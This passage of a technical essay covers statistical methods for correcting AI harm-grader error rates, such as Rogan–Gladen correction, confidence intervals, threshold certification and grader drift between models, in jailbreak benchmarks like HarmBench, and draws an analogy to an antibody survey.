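The experiments by Bunse and colleagues on book reviews and telescope recordings are the best available test of smoothing on a classifier's errors. They trained each classifier on 20,000 labelled items. On a severity scale, their error measure is the average error in the share of items above a cut-off, taken over all possible cut-offs, so 0.03 means three percentage points.

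The table gives results for batches with every possible mix of categories and for batches with realistic mixes. The last two methods use the classifier's probability scores instead of its predicted labels.

| Method | Reviews, all mixes | Reviews, realistic | Telescope, all mixes | Telescope, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting predictions | 0.0534 | 0.0295 | 0.0422 | 0.0574 |
| Least squares | 0.0306 | 0.0166 | 0.0259 | 0.0211 |
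| Least squares with smoothness penalty | 0.0306 | 0.0166 | 0.0226 | 0.0140 |
| D'Agostini's procedure with smoothing | 0.0311 | 0.0167 | 0.0207 | 0.0137 |
| Iteration on probability scores | 0.0217 | 0.0145 | 0.0192 | 0.0126 |
| Iteration on probability scores, smoothed | 0.0194 | 0.0145 | 0.0187 | 0.0118 |

With five star ratings, adding a smoothness penalty to least squares made no difference. With twelve energy classes, the penalty reduced the least-squares error by a third on realistic mixes, and D'Agostini's procedure gave about the same improvement. The best method on the twelve classes combined probability scores with a smoothness penalty and had an error of 0.0095. On each of four further datasets with ten classes, D'Agostini's procedure beat unpenalised least squares over the full range of mixes.

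One would expect this if smoothing helps by controlling the noise that many similar categories create, although the datasets also differ in other ways. Most graders have few categories, so they resemble the book reviews more than the telescope data. Switching from labels to probability scores helped on both datasets, and evaluators can try this with any grader that outputs probabilities.

Bunse and colleagues tuned the amount of smoothing on 1,000 validation batches with known true distributions, which gave the smoothed methods an advantage that evaluators rarely have. They controlled noise through smoothing, so their results provide little evidence about stopping early.

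### Merging levels before or after unfolding

Evaluators who only want the harmful-output rate could unfold all five levels and add up levels 3 to 5. They could also merge the levels first, counting verdicts of 3 or more as flags, and then use the Rogan–Gladen estimate. If the labelled sample has the same mix of severity levels as the fairly safe model, the grader has a pooled sensitivity of 87.5% and a pooled false-positive rate of 2.3%. For 1,000 outputs with that mix, both approaches give 12% on average, but the standard error is 4.0 percentage points for unfolding first and 1.2 points for merging first.

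Zech found something similar in *Analysis of distorted measurements*. He unfolded 40 narrow ranges, merged them into 20, and got a much less smooth result than from unfolding 20 ranges directly. When the estimate for one noisy category is too high, the estimate for the next is usually too low, so adding them up cancels some of the errors, but not all.

Merging first goes wrong when the mix of severities changes. The pooled sensitivity is an average over the harmful levels:

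s = Σ w_i s_i

where s_i is the probability that the grader flags an output at level i, and w_i is the share of harmful outputs at that level. The false-positive rate is a similar average over the harmless levels. In the example, the grader flags none of the outputs at level 1, 25% at level 2, 75% at level 3 and all of those at levels 4 and 5. The pooled rates would be independent of the mix only if these probabilities were equal within each group.

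A second model has more borderline outputs, with shares of 60%, 28%, 9%, 2% and 1% at levels 1 to 5. Its harmful-output rate is also 12%, and the grader's response matrix is unchanged. But the grader flags 16.75% of its outputs, and correcting this figure with the old pooled rates gives an estimate of 17.0%. The second model looks more harmful than the first only because it produces more outputs that are nearly harmful.

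A useful compromise is to give level 2 its own category and merge only levels 3 to 5. The table compares the three choices for the second model. The total error is the square root of the mean squared error, so it combines bias and standard error. All errors are in percentage points.

| True categories | Average estimate | Bias | Standard error, 1,000 outputs | Total error, 1,000 outputs | Total error, 10,000 outputs |
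|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two (1–2, 3–5) | 17.0% | +5.0 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Three (1, 2, 3–5) | 10.5% | −1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Five | 12.0% | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 1.5 |

Using three categories halves the error at 1,000 outputs because level 2 causes most of the bias. At 10,000 outputs, five categories do about as well, since a larger sample reduces noise but not bias.

Types of harm create the same problem. If a grader catches 95% of harmful answers about weapons but 60% of those about harassment, its pooled sensitivity is 88% when four-fifths of the harmful answers concern weapons and 67% when only one-fifth do. This case is often easier to fix, because in benchmarks such as HarmBench each prompt targets a known type of harm. The evaluator can measure s and f separately for each type of prompt, correct each rate, and average the corrected rates, weighted by the number of outputs. Lee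 and colleagues recommend this approach when a grader's errors depend on a known feature such as response length, but it requires labelled outputs for each type. Unfolding across types is necessary only when the grader must identify the type, as in a sample of ordinary user conversations.

### Choosing categories and iterations

These results suggest the following procedure for a severity scale:

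1. Start with the fewest categories that answer the question, which is two if the report will give only a harmful-output rate.
2. Calculate how often the grader flags outputs at each original level, and recompute s and f for other plausible mixes, such as those of earlier models. If the corrected rate moves by less than its standard error, keep the two categories.
3. If it moves by more, separate the level that causes most of the movement and unfold again. Zech suggests as a rule of thumb that the standard error of each category should be less than half its estimated share. Richter aimed for at least 70% of the recorded events from each true range to land in the matching range. The five-level grader fails both tests.
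4. Run the iterations until they converge. Zech reports about 10,000 iterations per second on a simple laptop, so there is no need to stop early to save time.

If the converged estimate is too noisy, merging categories is usually better than stopping early. Both introduce bias, but the evaluator can examine the mix of severities that determines the bias from merging, whereas stopping early biases the result towards an arbitrary starting guess. Stopping early makes more sense for scales with ten or more levels that the evaluator cannot merge. In that case, Zech's procedure treats a reasonable-looking estimate as the truth, simulates about 100 sets of verdicts from it, and finds the number of iterations that recovers it with the smallest squared error. An evaluator who does this should also publish the converged estimate, so that readers can see how much the stopping point matters.

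Using a better grader helps more than grading more outputs. Zech estimated how many independent quantities his simulated data could determine. With strong blurring, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 events raised the number only from 7 to 9, whereas halving the blurring raised it to 10 with just 1,000 events.

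## Uncertainty in the corrected rate

A corrected rate has sampling error because the flagged rate p is measured on a limited number of outputs from the model under test, and s and f are estimated from a limited number of labelled outputs. Grading more outputs is an inexpensive way to reduce the error in p, but only more human labels can reduce the errors in s and f. When harm is rare, most of the uncertainty usually comes from f.

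### The variance formula

Small errors in p, f and s change the Rogan–Gladen estimate, θ̂ = (p − f)/(s − f), at these rates:

∂θ̂/∂p = 1/J

∂θ̂/∂f = −(1 − θ)/J

∂θ̂/∂s = −θ/J

If f is overestimated, for example, the correction subtracts too many false alarms and the estimate is too low. Each of the three inputs is a proportion with a binomial variance. If the labelled outputs and the test outputs are separate samples, the three errors are independent. Multiplying each variance by the square of its rate and adding them up gives

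Var(θ̂) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m0 + θ² s(1 − s)/m1] / J²

where n is the number of graded test outputs, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of harmless and harmful labelled outputs. Statisticians call this approach the delta method, and Lee and colleagues use it to derive the same formula.

Suppose again that the HarmBench classifier flags 20% of 1,000 outputs, and that s and f come from the 596 responses labelled by people. The corrected rate is 4.9%, with these errors:

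| Source of error | Sample size | Standard error of corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 1,000 test outputs | 1.6 points |
| False-positive rate | 326 harmless labels | 2.4 points |
| Sensitivity | 270 harmful labels | 0.06 points |
| All three | | 2.8 points |

A simple 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −0.7% to 10.5%. The error in f accounts for 70% of the variance. The error in s barely matters because it affects only the harmful outputs, which are few.

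The next table shows how the standard error changes with more grading and more harmless labels.

| Harmless labels | 1,000 test outputs | 10,000 test outputs | Unlimited test outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 326 | 2.8 points | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 2.1 points | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 3,000 | 1.7 points | 0.9 points | 0.8 points |

With 326 harmless labels, grading ten times as many outputs reduces the error by less than half a point. A grader with fewer false alarms needs fewer labels. At a true rate of 5% and with unlimited grading, reaching a standard error of one point takes about 1,800 harmless labels for the HarmBench classifier and about 370 for a grader with the error rates that Timm and colleagues measured (f = 2.3% and s = 76.4%).

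Error in the sensitivity s matters more as the true rate rises. For Timm and colleagues' grader, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless labels, it outweighs the error in f when the true rate is above about 26%. The true rate in tests of strong jailbreaks can easily be higher than that.

The formula assumes that evaluators sampled the labelled outputs at random within each true category. Its binomial variances are wrong if they sampled by verdict instead, as in the earlier example with 200 flagged and 200 unflagged labels. The 81.6% estimate of s in that example depended on four missed outputs. Treating the 164 harmful labels as a simple random sample gives s a standard error of 3.0 percentage points, while the weighted calculation gives 7.4.

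### Comparing two models

Errors in f matter much less for the difference between two models, provided that s and f are the same for both. The difference between their corrected rates is

θ̂₁ − θ̂₂ = (p₁ − p₂)/J

so the f in the numerator cancels. If the classifier flags 20% of one model's outputs and 25% of another's, with 1,000 outputs each, the corrected rates differ by about 6 points. The standard error of the difference is 2.3 points. An evaluator who combined the two models' separate standard errors as if they were independent would get 4.0 points and might wrongly dismiss the difference as noise. More grading also helps here: with 10,000 outputs per model, the standard error falls to 0.7 points.

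Evaluators who compare models should therefore calculate an interval for the difference, as well as one for each rate.

### An interval for small counts

The simple interval can include negative rates, and it is unreliable when counts are small. If a grader had no false positives in the labelled sample, the formula would treat f as exactly zero. Lee and colleagues use an interval that Lang and Reiczigel proposed for disease surveys in 2014. It adds a few imaginary observations to each sample:

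p̃ = (np + z²/2)/(n + z²)

f̃ = (m0 f + 1)/(m0 + 2)

s̃ = (m1 s + 1)/(m1 + 2)

For a 95% interval, z = 1.96. Using these values and the enlarged sample sizes in the earlier formulas gives an adjusted estimate θ̃ and standard error σ̃. The interval is

θ̃ + d ± zσ̃

d = 2z² [θ̃ s̃(1 − s̃)/(m1 + 2) − (1 − θ̃) f̃(1 − f̃)/(m0 + 2)]

with any part below 0 or above 1 cut off. The shift d allows for the fact that θ̂ itself depends on the estimates of s and f. In the worked example, the interval is 0% to 10.2%.

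Lee and colleagues tested the interval in simulations where "positive" meant a correct answer. The grader had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. They varied the true rate from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, with 1,000 test outputs and 100 labels in each category, and repeated each setting 10,000 times. The interval's coverage was close to 95% throughout. Intervals around the uncorrected rate had coverage near zero at most true rates. Results were similar for three other combinations of sensitivity and specificity, and for a larger sample of 500 labels.

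They also used GPT-4.1-mini to judge which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, and estimated the win rates of six models. In 100 random splits of the data, with 10% used as the labelled sample, coverage was 95% to 99%, but the estimates were imprecise, with intervals 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

These are good tests of the formula, but the grader's error rates were the same in the labelled and test samples by design. The simulations also included no true rates between 0 and 5%, where many harmful-output rates lie.

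### How many labels of each kind

If evaluators can choose how many outputs of each true category to label, an equal split is usually wasteful. Minimising the variance formula for a fixed total gives

m0/m1 = [(1 − θ)/θ] √[f(1 − f) / (s(1 − s))]

Lee and colleagues simplify this for a grader with low error rates:

m0/m1 ≈ [(1 − p)/p] √[f/(1 − s)]

Evaluators first label a pilot sample, for example ten outputs of each kind, to roughly estimate s and f. They then use the rule to divide the remaining labels. In the simulations, this gave shorter intervals than an equal split.

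In the worked example, the simplified rule gives about ten harmless labels for every harmful one, whereas the exact formula gives about 45. They differ because the rule uses p in place of θ, and most of the flagged outputs here are false alarms. With 596 labels, both allocations still give a standard error of about 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 for the original split, so a noisy pilot is good enough.

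The exact formula would leave only 13 harmful outputs for estimating s. That would be a poor choice if the evaluator planned to reuse the labels, because a later model might have a true rate of 50%, where errors in s matter much more. A labelled sample meant for many models should include enough harmful outputs to estimate s as precisely as the most harmful model requires.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

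A survey from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic shows how uncertainty in f can overwhelm a low rate. *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues, 2020) reports that 50 of 3,330 residents tested on 3 and 4 April 2020, or 1.5%, were positive for antibodies to the virus. After weighting the sample to match the county's population and correcting for test errors, the researchers estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected. This implied that there had been 50 to 85 times as many infections as confirmed cases, and that the virus killed only 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected.

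The specificity estimate came from 401 blood samples without antibodies, nearly all taken before the pandemic reached the county. Two of them tested positive, so the estimate of f was about 0.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 1.7%. If f were 1.7%, false positives alone would account for about 57 positive tests among 3,330 people, more than the total number of positive tests in the survey.

Bendavid and colleagues used the delta method, but their intervals were too narrow. In one scenario, using the manufacturer's 371 negative samples, they estimated 2.49% with an interval of 1.80% to 3.17%, about 0.7 points either side. By the variance formula, uncertainty in specificity alone contributes 0.8 points either side.

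Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the survey. They treated the infection rate, sensitivity and specificity as unknown, gave each a uniform prior, and modelled the three sets of counts together:

- 50 positive tests among 3,330 residents
- 399 negative tests among 401 samples without antibodies
- 103 positive tests among 122 samples with antibodies

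The 95% interval for the infection rate was 0 to 1.8%. This model did not weight the sample to match the county, which explains part of the difference from the original estimates. But the interval shows that the test results alone could not rule out an infection rate near zero.

The same counts show why small samples need care. Without weighting, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is 1.2%. The simple interval runs from 0.2% to 2.1% and wrongly seems to rule out zero. Lee and colleagues' interval runs from 0 to 2.1%, much closer to the Bayesian result. The difference comes mostly from the imaginary false positive, which has a large effect when there are only two real ones.

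The final version of the survey, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), narrowed the uncertainty by pooling more data, from 14 assessments of the test's specificity and 4 of its sensitivity. Its unweighted estimate was still 1.2%, with an interval of 0.7% to 1.8%. The narrower interval is valid only if the test had the same error rates in all of the assessments.

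Gelman and Carpenter had already rejected that assumption for an earlier set of 13 specificity studies and 3 sensitivity studies. They let the error rates vary from study to study, which widened the interval to 0% to 16%. The upper limit was high because three studies were too few to rule out a very low sensitivity in the survey. A stronger prior, which assumed that error rates vary only modestly between studies, gave an interval of 0.1% to 2.1%. Evaluators face a similar choice when they combine labelled samples from several models.

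### Simulating the uncertainty

The variance formula applies to two categories. For more categories, or for small counts, evaluators can simulate the uncertainty. D'Agostini did this in 2010 with random draws, each of which follows these steps:

1. Draw every column of the response matrix from its Dirichlet distribution.
2. Use the drawn matrix and the starting shares to calculate q_ij, the probability that an output with verdict j belongs to category i.
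3. For each verdict, draw an expected count μ_j from a gamma distribution. With a flat prior, this distribution has shape n_j + 1 and rate 1.
4. Round μ_j to a whole number, divide that many outputs among the true categories by a multinomial draw with probabilities q_ij, and rescale the result so that it adds up to μ_j.
5. Add up the outputs in each category and divide by the category's efficiency.

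The estimate is the average over many draws, and the spread of the draws gives its uncertainty, including the correlations between categories. The scheme does not use a normal approximation and never produces a negative count. The gamma distribution matches the Poisson counts that physicists assume. An evaluator who fixed the number of outputs in advance can divide each set of μ_j by its sum to get a draw from a Dirichlet distribution.

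Each draw has to run through every iteration. If all the draws start from the same shares, taken from the previous iteration, their spread is much too small. As shown earlier for two categories, one iteration moves the estimate only a fraction ρ² of the way to its limit, so only that fraction of an error in p or f reaches the result. In the worked example, ρ² is 0.19 near the limit, and draws from a fixed, converged starting point would give a standard error of about 0.8 points instead of 2.8. D'Agostini's paper shows results on simulated distributions but does not report coverage.

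A simpler scheme avoids the problem by drawing a response matrix and a set of verdict probabilities, running all the iterations on them, and recording the final estimate. With so few categories, repeating this a few thousand times takes little computation.

PyUnfold calculates the uncertainty with formulas. Bourbeau and Hampel-Arias split the covariance matrix into one part for the verdict counts and another for the response matrix. Both parts depend on derivatives, and the software updates these at every iteration, following Adye's correction to the 1995 error formula. With two categories, if D_k is the derivative of the kth estimate with respect to p, the update near the limit is

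D_{k+1} = (1 − ρ²) D_k + ρ²/J

The 1995 formula omits the first term, which carries over the effect of p on the previous estimate, so it gives ρ²/J. The full update converges to 1/J, as in the variance formula. In the worked example, the standard error from the flagged rate would be 0.3 points with the 1995 formula and 1.6 points with the corrected one.

Another option is the bootstrap. The evaluator resamples the test outputs and the labelled outputs with replacement, then recalculates R and the corrected rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the corrected rates form the interval. The resampling should copy the original design, so labelled outputs that were sampled by verdict should be resampled by verdict. The final Santa Clara paper used a bootstrap.

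The bootstrap fails when a count is zero. If the labelled sample contains no false positives, neither does any resample, and f appears to be known exactly. Dirichlet draws avoid this problem.

### Intervals after early stopping

All these methods measure how much an estimate varies by chance, but not the bias from stopping the iterations early. A bootstrap that runs four iterations from a uniform start has the same bias in every resample.

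In the worked example, the true rate is 4.9%, and four iterations starting from 50% give an average estimate of 8.2%. This estimate looks more precise than the converged one because its standard error, including the uncertainty in s and f, is about 1.6 points rather than 2.8. But its bias is twice its standard error, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate only about half the time.

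Grading more outputs makes coverage worse because it shrinks the standard error but not the bias. With unlimited test outputs, the standard error falls to about 1.2 points, and only about a fifth of the intervals contain the true rate. An evaluator who stops iterating early because there are many categories should check coverage in simulations where the true distribution is far from the starting guess.

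### Several outputs from one prompt

The term p(1 − p)/n treats the test outputs as independent. Evaluators often sample several outputs from each prompt, and these tend to be similar. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, give each prompt its own probability of producing a behaviour, such as a toxic answer or a refusal. They estimate each probability from repeated outputs with a beta distribution, then combine the estimates into an overall rate or another summary, such as the number of prompts whose probability exceeds a threshold. They treat the grader's verdicts as fixed, so their intervals do not include uncertainty in s and f.

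How much the similarity matters depends on what the rate is meant to describe. Suppose the 1,000 outputs in the worked example are ten answers to each of 100 prompts, and two verdicts on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. If the prompts are a sample from a wider population, the variance of p is larger by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5

The 1,000 outputs then provide as much information as about 180 independent ones, and the standard error of the corrected rate rises from 2.8 to 4.3 points. If the rate describes only those 100 prompts, differences between prompts add no sampling error, and the standard error is 2.6 points. Evaluators should therefore say whether the rate describes only the benchmark's prompts. Most readers will probably take it as evidence about other prompts too.

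Labelled outputs can be correlated in the same way, because a grader that misclassifies one refusal to a prompt is likely to misclassify similar refusals. This correlation matters even when the test prompts are fixed, if the labelled outputs come from other prompts. If it doubled the variance of f in the worked example and the test outputs were independent, the standard error would be 3.7 points. Bootstrapping whole prompts, with all their outputs, accounts for these correlations without a formula.

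The Santa Clara survey had a related problem, because adults could bring a child from the same household. Before correction for test errors, allowing for households widened the interval for the weighted rate from 2.2–3.4% to 1.5–4.2%. Much of the widening was probably due to the unequal weights, because the narrower interval is what 3,330 equally weighted people would give.

### Certifying that a rate is below a threshold

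Sometimes the question is only whether a model's failure rate is below an agreed limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, present a statistical test for this. The test assumes that the true rate is at least τ, the limit, and certifies the model only if the flagged rate is too low to be plausible under that assumption. A model exactly at the limit would have an expected flagged rate of

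p_τ = f + Jτ

The flagged rate has to fall below this by a margin that allows for all three sources of error. For a 5% risk of certifying a model at the limit, the cut-off is

c = p_τ − 1.645 √[p_τ(1 − p_τ)/n + (1 − τ)² f(1 − f)/m0 + τ² s(1 − s)/m1]

The expression under the root is the numerator of the variance formula, evaluated at θ = τ. With fewer labels, the margin grows and the test becomes harder to pass.

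For the HarmBench classifier, with 1,000 test outputs and a limit of 5%, p_τ is 20.1% and the cut-off is 16.3%. A completely harmless model would have an expected 16% of its outputs flagged, so it would pass only about 55% of the time. If s and f were known exactly, the cut-off would be 18.0% and the harmless model would pass about 96% of the time. With the existing labels, the limit would have to be about 9% for a harmless model to pass 95% of the time.

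Feng and colleagues call this loss of power the "Oracle Gap", after an imaginary tester who knows s and f. They prove that, with enough graded outputs, a test that uses estimated error rates always fails more good models than the oracle's test does. In their synthetic experiment, with 100 human labels, 10,000 graded outputs and a limit of 25%, no practical method matched the oracle. More labels narrow the gap, and so does reliable prior knowledge that restricts s and f to a plausible range.

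They also tested the method on real data. Two small language models classified comments from the Jigsaw and Hate Speech datasets, and Llama 3.1 8B judged whether the classifications were right. In a third experiment, two Llama models judged answers by Alpaca-7B to prompts from the SafeRLHF safety dataset. The risk of wrongly certifying a model stayed at about 5%. With a good grader, the test passed more of the models that should pass than a test using the human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels to correct the grader's average verdict directly, usually passed even more of them, but it also fell short of the oracle.

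Feng and colleagues describe the 5% limit as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem allows an additional error that shrinks only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures. This is a serious limitation for safety testing, where the limit might be 1% or lower. For rare failures, they suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds, which use exact binomial probabilities. They also advise choosing the grader on separate labels, because using the same labels to choose it and measure its errors can raise the risk of certifying a model that should fail.

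## Response matrices that differ between models

Evaluators usually measure a grader's error rates on one set of labelled outputs, then use them to correct the flagged rates of other models. In a prevalence shift, the harmful-output rate θ changes but the response matrix stays the same. In response drift, the matrix changes because the grader's sensitivity s or false-positive rate f is different on the new model's outputs.

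Unfolding can handle a prevalence shift of any size. The running example uses 596 labelled responses, 45.3% of them harmful, to correct the measured rate of a model whose true rate is 4.9%. The correction is still right on average, because p = f + Jθ holds for every value of θ. Lee and colleagues show that this works as long as the grader's verdict depends only on the true category of the output. Response drift violates that condition. If a model's flagged rate goes up, an evaluator can't tell from that rate alone whether the model became more harmful or the grader began to raise more false alarms.

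### The error from using an old matrix

Suppose that the labelled sample gives s and f, but on the new model the grader's true rates are s + Δs and f + Δf. The expected flagged rate is then

p = (s + Δs)θ + (f + Δf)(1 − θ)

The evaluator doesn't know about the change and applies the old correction, (p − f)/J. Substituting p gives θ plus an error:

bias = [θ·Δs + (1 − θ)·Δf] / J

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives an equivalent formula for graders that judge correctness. The J in the denominator is computed from the old matrix, so any drift has a larger effect when the grader is weak.

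In the running example, the HarmBench classifier has J = 0.814 and the model's true rate is 4.9%. If f is three points higher on this model than in the labelled sample, the bias is 0.951 × 0.03 / 0.814, or about 3.5 points, and the corrected rate averages 8.4%. The table gives the error, in percentage points, for other small changes.

| Change on the new model | Error at a true rate of 4.9% | Error at a true rate of 50% |
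|---|---|---|
| f rises by 3 points | +3.5 | +1.8 |
| s falls by 3 points | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| s and f both fall by 3 points | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| s falls and f rises by 3 points | +3.3 | 0 |

When harm is rare, nearly all the risk of error comes from f. In the third row, J does not change, yet the error is the largest in the table. This happens when a model's writing style makes all its outputs look slightly less harmful to the grader, whether or not they are harmful.

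More data doesn't reduce this error. With 10,000 test outputs and 3,000 harmless labels, the standard error in the running example was 0.9 points, about a quarter of the bias from a three-point rise in f. A nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate only about 3% of the time.

Correcting the flagged rate may still be better than leaving it uncorrected. With f three points higher, the corrected rate of 8.4% is much closer to the true 4.9% than the flagged rate of 22.8% is. But if f on the new model were below about 5%, the correction would subtract far too many false alarms and return zero, and the flagged rate would be closer to the true rate.

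Drift also undermines comparisons between models. Earlier, flagged rates of 20% and 25% implied a difference of about six points in the true rates. That calculation assumed f was the same for both models and therefore cancelled. If f were five points higher on the second model, that alone would account for nearly the whole difference.

### Why error rates depend on the model

Models' outputs differ in length, tone, hedging and refusal habits, so the mix of outputs that are easy or hard to grade also differs between models. A pooled s or f changes with that mix, as it does with borderline outputs on the severity scale.

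The way a model refuses could have a large effect on its corrected rate. Suppose that the HarmBench classifier flags 2% of short refusals and 30% of refusals followed by discussion, and that the harmless outputs in the labelled sample are split evenly between the two. The pooled false positive rate f is then 16%, but f is 4.8% for a model whose refusals are short 90% of the time and 24.4% for one whose refusals are short 20% of the time. If both models have a true rate of 4.9%, correcting with the old matrix gives 0% for the first (after clipping) and 14.7% for the second.

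The 16% in the running example is this kind of average. Gao notes that the 596 responses come from many source models and attack methods. That variety suits a sample meant for general use, but it means that 16% may not be right for any particular model.

A grader might also be more lenient towards text from its own model family. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (*Balanced Accuracy*, 2025) recommend choosing graders by a measure equivalent to Youden's J. They test this in simulations where each grader has the same s and f for every model. They acknowledge this assumption and warn that self-preference and family preference would distort estimated rates whichever measure an evaluator used to choose the grader. To capture such biases, they advise including responses from several models in the labelled sample.

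### The same content in a different style

Comparisons between models usually mix differences in style with differences in content. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Know Thy Judge*. They took 100 responses with human labels, half harmful and half harmless, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet-point list, in a formal news tone, and as a story. A human annotator relabelled the rewritten responses and agreed with the original labels on 99% of the news versions and 100% of the other two. Four graders then judged every version.

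The story style had the largest effect. The last column of the table gives the result of the bias formula for a model with a true rate of 5% that writes everything as a story, when the evaluator uses the matrix from the original responses.

| Grader | s, original | s, story | f, original | f, story | Error in corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 88% | 64% | 22% | 14% | −13.3 points |
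| ShieldGemma | 50% | 30% | 10% | 4% | −16.8 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96% | 98% | 12% | 18% | +6.9 points |
| WildGuard | 98% | 88% | 12% | 6% | −7.2 points |

For a model that rarely produces harmful outputs, the eight-point fall in f matters more than the 24-point rise in the HarmBench classifier's false-negative rate, which Eiras and colleagues emphasise. The fall in f accounts for about 12 of the 13 points of error.

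In all four rows, s and f moved in the same direction, and they never moved in opposite directions in any of the twelve combinations of grader and style. The style seems to make a grader stricter or more lenient about everything, so the two parts of the bias add up instead of cancelling.

With 50 responses in each category, a change of eight points is only four responses, so the individual figures are rough. The errors in the table are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast, because no real model writes everything as a story. But the design is well suited to showing cause and effect, because the harmfulness of the responses stayed the same while the graders' verdicts changed.

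### Harm graders on different models

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct the same 520 harmful requests, with the same type of adversarial prompt. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 responses and found 22 harmful ones from Llama-2 and 26 from Llama-3. Eight graders judged the same responses.

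The HarmBench classifier flagged Llama-2 more often than Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation classifier did the reverse. The paper does not list s and f for each model, but they can be calculated from its counts.

| Grader and model | True rate | Flagged rate | s | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, Llama-2 | 4.2% | 4.4% | 17/22 = 77% | 6/498 = 1.2% |
| HarmBench classifier, Llama-3 | 5.0% | 1.9% | 10/26 = 38% | 0/494 = 0% |
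| OpenAI Moderation, Llama-2 | 4.2% | 3.5% | 7/22 = 32% | 11/498 = 2.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation, Llama-3 | 5.0% | 7.7% | 6/26 = 23% | 34/494 = 6.9% |

If an evaluator had labelled only the Llama-2 responses and used the resulting response matrix to correct the Llama-3 rates, the corrected rate would have been 0.9% with the HarmBench classifier and 18.5% with OpenAI's classifier, compared with a true rate of 5.0%. Both are further from the true rate than the uncorrected rates.

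The reasons differ by grader. Of the 16 harmful Llama-3 responses that the HarmBench classifier missed, 14 answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's classifier judges a response without the request, and 32 of its 34 false alarms on Llama-3 were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Llama-3's refusals probably mention the dangerous subject more often than Llama-2's do.

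The change in the HarmBench classifier's sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.01), and the change in the other grader's false-positive rate is very unlikely to be. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because there were only 48 harmful responses and one annotator. Some of the HarmBench classifier's misses may also reflect a different standard for misinformation. A careful evaluator wouldn't have used OpenAI's classifier here because it was such a weak grader, with a J of about 0.3 on Llama-2.

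The HarmBench classifier's false-positive rate also varies between labelled samples, from 0.6% on the 992 harmless responses in this study to 16% on the responses Gao used and 22% on the original responses used by Eiras and colleagues. Most of the 992 were probably plain refusals, since all eight graders passed 918 of the 1,040 responses. An evaluator who corrected these two models' rates with the matrix from the running example would get negative rates for both. Not all of this variation comes from the models, because the samples also differ in their prompts and labelling standards, but the cause makes little difference to someone reusing a published matrix.

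Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) compared a group of automated graders, used in a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, with human labels for a development set of 859 responses from 12 systems. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, they report that the group missed 16.4% of harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of harmless ones. They conclude that it was stable enough to rank systems but not to give precise absolute rates, and caution that its errors may vary between systems and with the length and format of responses.

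Their own results show that the false-positive rate f did not carry over to the benchmark, where the grader flagged only 18.65% of responses to adversarial prompts and 11.08% of responses to plain ones. Since f cannot exceed the expected flagged rate, it must have been less than half the published figure on these responses. Correcting the 18.65% with the published rates would give a harmful rate of −42%. The development set used only 15 original requests and a different group of systems, and either could explain the change in f.

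Maple and colleagues score each system by dividing its flagged rate by that of a fixed reference system, which they say removes part of the error common to all systems, but division does not remove false alarms. Suppose a grader with s = 90% and f = 10% judges two models whose true rates are 2% and 10%. Their flagged rates are 11.6% and 18%, so the ratio is about 1.6 instead of 5. The flagged rates still rank the models correctly, but the order would reverse if f were seven points higher on the safer model.

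### The largest audit of harm graders

The 6,642 human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* form the largest set of evidence on this question. The responses come from four models, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B, which received 100 requests from HarmBench in several adversarial forms. Annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for compliance, and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. By the paper's counts, 1,437 responses were harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The percentages printed beside these counts, 78% harmful and 22% harmless, appear to be swapped.)

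The researchers then tested four graders: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. They used a subset of 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and prompting method. Many of the accuracies were close to 50%, the level expected from guessing. Averaged over graders and prompting methods, responses from the smaller models were slightly harder to grade than those from the larger ones. The paper shows these averages only in a chart, but it reports that when requests had no adversarial changes, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% on Llama-3.1-8B to 58% on Gemma-27B.

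With equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, accuracy equals (1 + J)/2. The two accuracies therefore correspond to J values of about −0.10 and 0.16, compared with 0.814 in the running example. Dividing by either value would make the correction useless. The difference between the two accuracies is less certain. Each combination of model and prompting method had about 137 responses on average, so the 13-point gap is only about twice its standard error, and the paper singles it out from many possible comparisons.

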